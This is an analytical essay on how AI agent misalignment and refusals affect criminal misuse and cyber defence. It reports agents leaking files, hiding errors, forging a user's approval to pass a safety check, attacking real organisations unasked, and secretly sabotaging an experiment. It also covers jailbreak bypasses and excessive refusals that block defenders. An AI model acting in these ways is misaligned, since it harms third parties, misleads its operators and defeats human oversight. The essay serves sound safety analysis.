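An agent that leaks documents can also either hurt or help a malicious user. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) used a modified version of the agentic misalignment test, which Lynch and colleagues had developed to study how models treat the organisations they work for. Two models, which were trained for the paper to follow written rules, forwarded confidential documents to an outside address, while gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI open-weight model, declined the same prompt. The extortionist's agent might give away the files she had stolen if it had this fault, but she might not need to break in to get them if the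 company's agent had it.

Agents also hide failures from their operators. Anthropic observed this while training Opus 4. When given a false theorem to prove, the model worked out that it was false, then submitted a plausible-looking proof without mentioning the problem. OpenAI has disclosed similar behaviour in its internal models. Tech Times UK's *AI Model Claims It Doesn't Answer to Humans and Must Be 'Freed'* (2026) describes six incidents in which these models concealed errors, made up information, used tools without permission or tried to get around restrictions.

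This kind of misalignment does affect criminals, as the invented passwords in the 2025 espionage campaign may show, but developers are reducing it. During training, Anthropic uses a classifier to flag clear cases in which a model's final report contradicts what the model did. On a shared set of training tasks, it flagged 0.59% of episodes for Opus 4.6 and 0.18% for Mythos 5.1.

### How bad behaviour spreads

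Misaligned agents that help malicious users are a bigger worry than ones that betray them, because training that makes a model misaligned might also make it more likely to help with misuse. The main evidence is emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave badly in one narrow way makes it behave badly in many others.

Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 by fine-tuning models, or training them further, on examples in which the assistant wrote code containing security flaws. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the models learned to write insecure code but also began to give toxic and otherwise troubling answers to general questions. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear when the researchers used secure code or insecure code presented as educational.

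The educational examples are the most informative for a criminal. Their code was still insecure, but the user had a legitimate use for it, so the assistant was doing what the user wanted. Without the educational framing, the assistant gave users code that could get them hacked. So the trait that spread may have been a willingness to harm the user, rather than familiarity with dangerous code.

Bad financial advice also harms the person who asks for it. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) introduces a set of 6,000 examples in which the assistant gives subtly risky advice, such as investing an emergency fund in volatile assets or borrowing to speculate. After training on part of this set, a model answered 56 open-ended questions up to 1,000 times each, and GPT-4o marked the misaligned answers. A model trained this way has practised giving its own user harmful advice, and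 the training makes no exception for users who are criminals.

An extortionist who wanted a more ruthless agent might fine-tune an open-weight model on examples in which the assistant threatens victims on its user's behalf. Whether that agent would also act against her depends on how emergent misalignment works, and researchers disagree about that.

According to one account, a model trained to misbehave in one way learns a general disposition to misbehave. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises research which found that models fine-tuned on different kinds of bad behaviour converge on a shared internal representation of misalignment, apparently because general misbehaviour is easier to learn than a single kind. If so, an extortionist's agent might lie to her as readily as it threatens her victims.

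Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, instead found that the effect depends closely on the training data. They measured how near each test question was to the training examples in the original model's internal representation. After training, the model tended to give more evil answers to questions that were nearer to those examples. The rank correlation between distance and evilness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They found no single direction of misalignment that carried over from one model to another.

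If Li and colleagues are right, the extortionist's agent would behave worst on requests that resemble its training. Those would mostly be requests to threaten people, and she wants it to behave badly on those. It might be as honest as before when she asked it to count the stolen files. An agent trained on insecure code would be much worse for her, because it would misbehave on her programming requests.

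This is an inference from experiments on general questions. A direct test would give the same fine-tuned model a series of criminal jobs and check how faithfully it carried them out. The jobs would have to include one where lying to the operator helped the victim and one where it did not, because an agent that lied equally in both would be unreliable in general rather than protective of victims.

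### Cheating and cooperation with criminals

Developers can also teach bad behaviour by accident. During reinforcement learning, a model sometimes earns rewards by cheating, for instance by finding the answer to a task instead of working it out. Anthropic found that about half the computer-use environments in Mythos 5.1's training encouraged or allowed such shortcuts. In some, the model reached a login page without having been given a password and could earn a reward by guessing one. The behaviour spread to environments that had never rewarded it. In a test built to check for this behaviour, every Claude model the company tried looked for login details in every run.

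An agent that tends to guess passwords is more useful to an extortionist. But in Anthropic's later models, cooperation with misuse has not simply risen with cheating. Mythos 5.1 had one of the lowest rates of successful cheating in training of any recent Claude model, and was much less likely than Opus 5 to use leaked answers without telling the user. Yet it cooperated slightly more with human misuse than Opus 5 did. The two models differ in many ways, so this comparison cannot rule out a link between cheating and helping criminals, but it does show that a model that cheats less need not help criminals less.

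In January 2026, Anthropic compared models from several developers and found that Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 rarely helped with misuse or deceived their users, while earlier generations did both much more often. A criminal using one of those older models was therefore more likely to get help, but also more likely to be deceived.

Mythos 5.1 has a combination of traits that suits a criminal better. In about 4,100 simulated investigations, it was somewhat more willing than Opus 5 to help with misuse, and less likely than earlier models to invent a file's contents or falsely claim to have finished a task. The changes are small, and the publicly available version, Fable 5.1, has additional safeguards. Still, accidental protection requires an agent to become less dependable as it becomes more willing to do harm, whereas Mythos 5.1 became more dependable.

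Even when Fable 5.1 breaks rules, it mostly does so to complete the user's task. In one case, a safety check required the user's approval before the model could delete something, and the model made up a quotation in which the user gave permission. Anthropic found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored, and concluded that the model was trying to complete the user's task, not pursue a goal of its own.

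An honest manager would be alarmed to find that an agent had forged her approval, because the check existed to protect her. The extortionist might be pleased if the same habit led her agent to get past an obstacle on the victim's network. The agent would technically be misaligned with her instructions, but it would give her what she asked for.

### Attacks that nobody ordered

In mid-2026, agents from several developers attacked outside systems during tests without being asked to. *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) reports five cases disclosed by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, as well as a study by the UK's AI Security Institute in which agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) says the targets included "real people and organizations". In one case, described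 in CBS News' *AI models are behaving unexpectedly*, a model created fake identities and tried to persuade people to approve malicious code.

Nobody yet knows how common this is. In September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were examining tens of thousands of security incidents, but a total that large may include many trivial ones.

Anthropic has published the most detailed assessment, covering four incidents that involved four of its models, all of which were doing hacking exercises against fictional targets. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its target, copied user data in bulk and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database.

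Anthropic attributes the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which the models explained away evidence that their targets were real. It found no goals beyond the assigned exercise and no attempt by the models to hide what they had done. When it recreated one situation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models were willing about 30% of the time.

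Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack, but a criminal may be doing so. This form of misalignment could therefore be most common when the user is malicious or a professional security tester. It would add victims and might not spare the intended one. For example, if an extortionist's agent attacked a company with a similar name to her target's, she would fail against the target but still harm the other company.

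The biased reasoning could also help a malicious user. A common way to get an agent to attack someone is to tell it that the attack is an exercise. A careful agent might find evidence that the target company and its customers were real, and stop. Mythos 5 stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model, which Anthropic uses for internal research, stopped after it recognised that its target was real, but it usually carried on when researchers reran it from earlier points in the exercise.

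Opus 4.7 was more responsive to whether the attack was permitted. It was much less likely to proceed when clues were added that nobody had authorised the attack. That would protect a victim only if the agent came across such clues, and a criminal has every reason to make the attack look authorised.

### When misalignment would protect the public

To protect the public, an agent's disloyalty would have to depend on what the operator was doing to other people. The agent would have to turn on a criminal operator without being encouraged to, even if the operator lied about who had authorised the job. It would also have to recognise crimes accurately enough that it rarely turned on honest users. Finally, it would have to act before the harm was done, since emailing a regulator after copying a company's files doesn't keep those files private.

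Of these behaviors, reporting wrongdoing comes closest to limiting misuse, because the victim's interests at least appear to influence what the agent does. But whether agents report depends heavily on their instructions, and some of their reports are about harmless acts, such as dumping clean water. Blackmail depends on a threat to the agent, not on harm to a victim. Emergent misalignment and false claims of success can harm any user, malicious or not. The agents behind the reckless attacks of 2026 were trying too hard to complete their tasks.

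Whistleblowing is also a poor safeguard against misuse because developers are trying to eliminate it. Anthropic's audit counts "unprompted leaking to expose wrongdoing" as a fault, so a lower score is better. Anthropic has good reasons for this, since a model can easily misread a situation, but if developers succeed, they will remove the only observed form of betrayal that even roughly targets wrongdoers.

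A developer could keep the behaviour and make it more accurate. But an agent trained to report serious crimes would be a deliberate safeguard, which the developer could test for false accusations and correct.

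## Whether deliberate refusal can replace accidental failure

A developer can test when its model refuses and retrain it if it refuses the wrong people. Nobody can do that with accidental failures, because nobody chooses which users they affect. An agent that botches one job in five does so for hospitals as well as extortionists, whereas an ideal refusal system would always stop the extortionists without hindering the hospitals. Refusals might also improve with capability, since a model that understands more about break-ins should be better at recognising one. In practice, attackers have got past many refusals, and safeguards have blocked a lot of legitimate work.

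### Refusals in recorded attacks

The man who used a stolen copy of Claude to break into at least 14 companies met few refusals. Across more than 1,000 sessions, OALABS found nine policy violations recorded by Claude and one by Codex, about one per hundred sessions. The count may miss milder objections made in conversation. He used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex, which were at least a generation behind the leading models. OALABS thinks their age may have made them less likely to refuse.

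Most of the violations came when he asked how to make money from the stolen data. According to Help Net Security, the models often correctly classified this as unlikely to be part of a legitimate security test. But he already had the data by then, and he eventually got suggestions that included extortion.

A break-in can look like authorised testing until the intruder tries to profit from it. OALABS says the only difference between a security test and a ransomware attack is often "who pays for the report". Even a law-following agent could refuse only after recognising the crime, and by then it might have done most of the work.

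Cisco Talos also concluded from its collection of attackers' logs that safeguards provided little protection. Most of the attackers overcame the models' objections.

| Operator | What the model objected to | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| The novice with the Android televisions | Further work on the attack software | The operator already had the basic tool, but struggled to get it repaired |
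| The attacker of Telegram apps | Looking for weaknesses in an app | The operator switched to an uncensored model, which did the work |
| The mail operator | Sending account notices to people who might have no account | The model withdrew its objection |
| A Brazilian security tester, possibly working legitimately | Running an exploit against a live website, and making a fake staff form to collect passwords | The model declined both, but tried to break into other systems in other sessions |

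In the mail case, the model first called the plan "phishing-adjacent". When the operator disputed this, the model dropped its objection and produced an innocent explanation for evidence that the addresses came from other companies. Better reasoning may help a model recognise a crime, but it can also help the model find reasons to drop an objection.

The refusals still slowed some attackers. The Telegram attacker argued with the first model for a long time, and the novice had to keep persuading the agent to continue. A model repeatedly demanded proof of permission from another beginner, who was looking for security flaws to report for money. In one exchange, it agreed only to checks that would not change anything on the company's systems. Refusals, like errors, seem to hinder unskilled people most, because they can't do the refused work themselves.

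These cases probably make refusal look weaker than it is, because someone who gives up after the first refusal leaves no attack for researchers to find.

### What attackers lose by getting past a refusal

A refusal may offer some protection even after an attacker gets past it, because the method used to defeat it can also make the model's answers worse. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this loss. They made models refuse harmless questions in mathematics and biology, got past the refusals in eight ways, and checked the answers. If *B* is the original model's accuracy and *J* is its accuracy on the questions it answers after the bypass, the jailbreak tax is

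(*B* − *J*) / *B*.

A model whose accuracy falls from 90% to 60% has lost a third of its accuracy. In tests of models from 2024, Nikolić and colleagues found losses of up to 92% in mathematics, though some methods barely reduced accuracy.

Newer models lose much less capability when their refusals are bypassed. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 bypass methods on Anthropic's models, using five sets of science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest effort setting lost 7.7%. Even after this loss, Opus 4.6 scored higher on every set than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did without a bypass.

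The strongest method reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only about 2%. In a separate test with 25 harmful biology requests, it got past Anthropic's filters 92 to 100% of the time, depending on the model. Anthropic has since added stronger safeguards to its most capable public models. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it describes breaking their cybersecurity safeguards as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

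The jailbreak tax is an accidental protection, because no developer designed its safeguards to make a model less accurate once someone defeats them. It also seems to fade as models improve, and Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on it when arguing that a model is safe.

The loss in performance may last longer for agents than for chatbots. Zhu and colleagues found larger losses on questions that needed more reasoning, and a version of Opus 4.6 lost 40% on average in a preliminary test on an agent task. Suppose an extortionist's agent would normally succeed against 15 of 30 companies. A 40% loss would reduce that to nine, but she could get back to 15 by attacking 50 companies.

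### Open refusal or secretly poor work

A developer that wants to deny criminals a model's full ability can have it refuse openly or pretend to help while doing poor work. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, favours openness. Under a passage quoted in the commentary *Open Problems With Claude’s Constitution*, Claude should either help as well as it can or make clear where it is falling short. It may keep its reasons to itself, but should act as a "transparent conscientious objector".

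The constitution allows Claude to withhold help but prohibits "deceptively sandbagging", which means deliberately giving a worse answer while implying that Claude can do no better. A user who receives such an answer may act on it without knowing that anything is wrong.

In June 2026, Anthropic introduced a safeguard that secretly made Claude Fable 5's answers less effective when someone asked for help building frontier language models. The system openly passed requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026) quotes Anthropic's estimate that the hidden safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers and developers objected strongly, and Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that the company apologised the day after the release and promised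 to make the safeguard visible.

Anthropic aimed this safeguard at competitors rather than criminals, but the main argument for secrecy applies to both. Someone who sees a refusal knows that the attempt failed and can adjust the next one. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* points out that a slightly worse answer gives much less feedback. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes Anthropic's explanation that people can probe a visible safeguard, so making it robust takes time. A hidden one could have a narrower target and affect fewer innocent users.

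Secretly poor work could also mean that criminals again have to check what an agent tells them. Suppose a criminal would lose nine times as much by acting on a false report as they would gain by acting on a true one. They then need more than 90% of the agent's reports to be true. If the agent is normally right 95% of the time, but its developer secretly spoils one in ten of the correct reports, only 85.5% will be true. The criminal would then have to check the agent's work or do without it.

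Covert degradation works less well if the attacker can recognise the deliberately poor work. One commenter on the essay predicted that China would soon learn to spot it and treat it as a refusal. Another doubted this, because someone who has never seen the model's best work has nothing to compare it with. But an attacker with an automatic checker doesn't need that comparison. If an exploit fails, the attacker can try again or switch models without knowing whether the failure was deliberate. Covert degradation would therefore work best on tasks with slow feedback, where accidental errors already give the most protection.

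Pretending to help while secretly sabotaging the work could make an attack more harmful. If an agent deliberately wrote faulty encryption for ransomware, victims might be unable to recover their files even if they paid, as with the Sicarii ransomware. An agent that refused would at least not destroy the files itself.

The harm to wrongly suspected users is easier to predict. A security engineer who receives an open refusal loses some time but knows to look elsewhere. If the agent instead secretly does a poor job of checking her company's servers, she may believe they are safe when they aren't. She also can't report a mistake she doesn't know about, so the developer misses complaints that would help make the safeguard more accurate.

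A hidden safeguard could make even users it never affects suspicious. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* reports that its author and several friends in AI safety research hesitated to use Fable at all because they could not tell whether their projects would trigger the hidden limits. Anthropic warned that its visible safeguard might block more innocent requests while the company refined it, but those users would at least know what had happened.

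Models sometimes sabotage work on their own initiative. Anthropic describes a case in which Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an AI experiment, secretly replaced part of it with zeros and let the run appear successful. It admitted this only when asked directly. Several other models also interfered without permission, but disclosed what they had done. The Gemini case is a rare example of an agent secretly sabotaging work because it objected to it, but the operator was an AI lab doing research, not a criminal.

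### Models that nobody supervises

Neither kind of safeguard works if an attacker can use a model that lacks it. Some open-weight models come with few restrictions, and people can strip the safety training from others. BOSSAI's creator switched to such models after commercial ones refused him. Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* reports that after the providers of leading models banned state-sponsored groups, the groups moved their research to such models too. OALABS thinks a less restrictive model, such as Kimi, could probably have carried out the break-ins at the 14 companies.

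Attackers who switch from the best closed model to the best open-weight one lose some capability. Mantell and Stewart found that open-weight models lag by six or seven months in cybersecurity. If the same lag applied to METR's time horizons, switching would cut the 50% horizon from 27 hours to between seven and nine hours, until open-weight models caught up.

Refusals by the leading developers therefore delay determined attackers more than they stop them. The delay is most valuable if defenders use the extra time. Before releasing Fable 5 to the public, Anthropic gave a small group of organisations access to a model of the same class so they could find and fix flaws before attackers exploited them.

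Fable 5's open fallback to Opus 4.8 also limits criminals less than a complete refusal would. Anthropic found that Fable performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks, because its safeguards pass those tasks to the older model. Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards, but it is newer than Opus 4.5, the model in the OALABS case.

### The cost to defenders

In July 2026, an autonomous agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how its staff tried to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. They first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the records contained real attack commands. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines and did in hours what would usually take days.

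Cisco Talos attributes the intrusion to an unreleased OpenAI model that had escaped from a test, and says that having to change models delayed Hugging Face's response. It uses the term "safety penalty" for the friction that arises when safeguards meant to protect the general public obstruct legitimate security work. Talos' own logs include attackers who lost time to refusals, so its view that attackers face no such penalty goes too far. But an attacker can choose when to start and can find a suitable model beforehand, while a defender may discover in the middle of an attack that a model refuses to help.

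OALABS had similar trouble. While building a program to analyse the attacker's logs, its researchers ran into several Claude policy violations of their own.

Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, measured how often models refuse to help people defend computer systems. The 2,390 requests came from a competition in which students protect live systems from professional attackers, so every request had a legitimate purpose. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of them. The rate was 34.3% for analysing malicious software and 43.8% for "system hardening" (making a system harder to attack). These figures include both outright refusals and vague answers that avoided useful detail.

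The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of those that did not. Students who said they had permission were refused more often than those who did not, perhaps because the models associated such statements with attackers. A safeguard that relies on a request's wording will often stop defenders, because they have to discuss the same things as attackers.

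Refusals cause more trouble when the defender is an agent. A person who is refused can rephrase the request or do the work by hand, but Campbell and colleagues warn that an agent might leave the system exposed and report that the job is done. If an agent had to analyse malicious software and then harden the system, and was refused at the rates above, it would get through both steps only about 37% of the time. Newer models may do better. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 rarely refuse harmless requests in the general areas it tested, but Fable's cybersecurity safeguards are separate, and Anthropic made them broad so it could release the model sooner.

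OALABS opposes making models refuse more security work. Help Net Security notes that the added refusals could hurt defenders more than attackers, who can turn to older or less restrictive models. Hugging Face says its experience is not an argument against safeguards, but it advises companies to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack.

A provider can also decide which requests to refuse based on who is asking. Anthropic gives Mythos 5, which lacks some of Fable's restrictions, only to partners it has vetted. This should allow more legitimate work than judging each request by its wording, but companies that have not been vetted will lack access when they are attacked. Vetted defenders' accounts would also be worth stealing, as ordinary accounts already are.

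### Decoys

Companies can also protect themselves with decoys, which work whichever model an attacker uses. Karpf recommends false passwords and worthless databases. Nick Biasini of Cisco Talos told Axios, "Don't trust model guardrails," and urged companies to build "honeypots", fake systems that trap intruders' agents.

A planted password can belong to an unused account. Employees have no reason to log in, so an alarm on the account should rarely go off by mistake, although one of the company's own agents might try the password.

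Decoys exploit an agent's tendency to treat what it finds as genuine. The agent in the 2025 espionage campaign mistook public information for a discovery. Such an agent might also report a worthless database as valuable, and its operator could spend hours on it. Planting false documents would mislead an attacker much as covert degradation does, but without worsening the model's work for honest users.

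Neither Karpf nor Biasini gives figures for how often agents fall for decoys, but a simple calculation shows that an agent would have to recognise decoys very reliably to avoid them all. Suppose a company plants five false passwords, and an agent tries every password it believes to be real. If the agent has an 80% chance of recognising each decoy, independently of the others, it will recognise all five in only about 33% of attacks and set off an alarm in the other 67%.

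To have a 95% chance of avoiding all five decoys, the agent would have to recognise each one about 99% of the time. With 20 decoys, it would need 99.7%. A company can therefore make the agent's task harder by adding decoys, provided that they differ. If all 20 share a telltale sign, an agent that notices it can avoid them all.

Better models may learn to recognise decoys, but the evidence is indirect. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 often recognises when it is being tested, sometimes without saying so, and a model that can do this might also recognise a fake database. However, in the incidents of mid-2026, Claude models explained away evidence that their targets were real. An attacker could tell the agent to expect decoys, but it would then probably reject some real passwords too.

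A decoy must stop the attack as well as fool the agent. In an attack as fast as the PaperCut campaign, most security teams could not react to an alarm in time. A company would do better to have the decoy automatically cut off the computer that used the false password.
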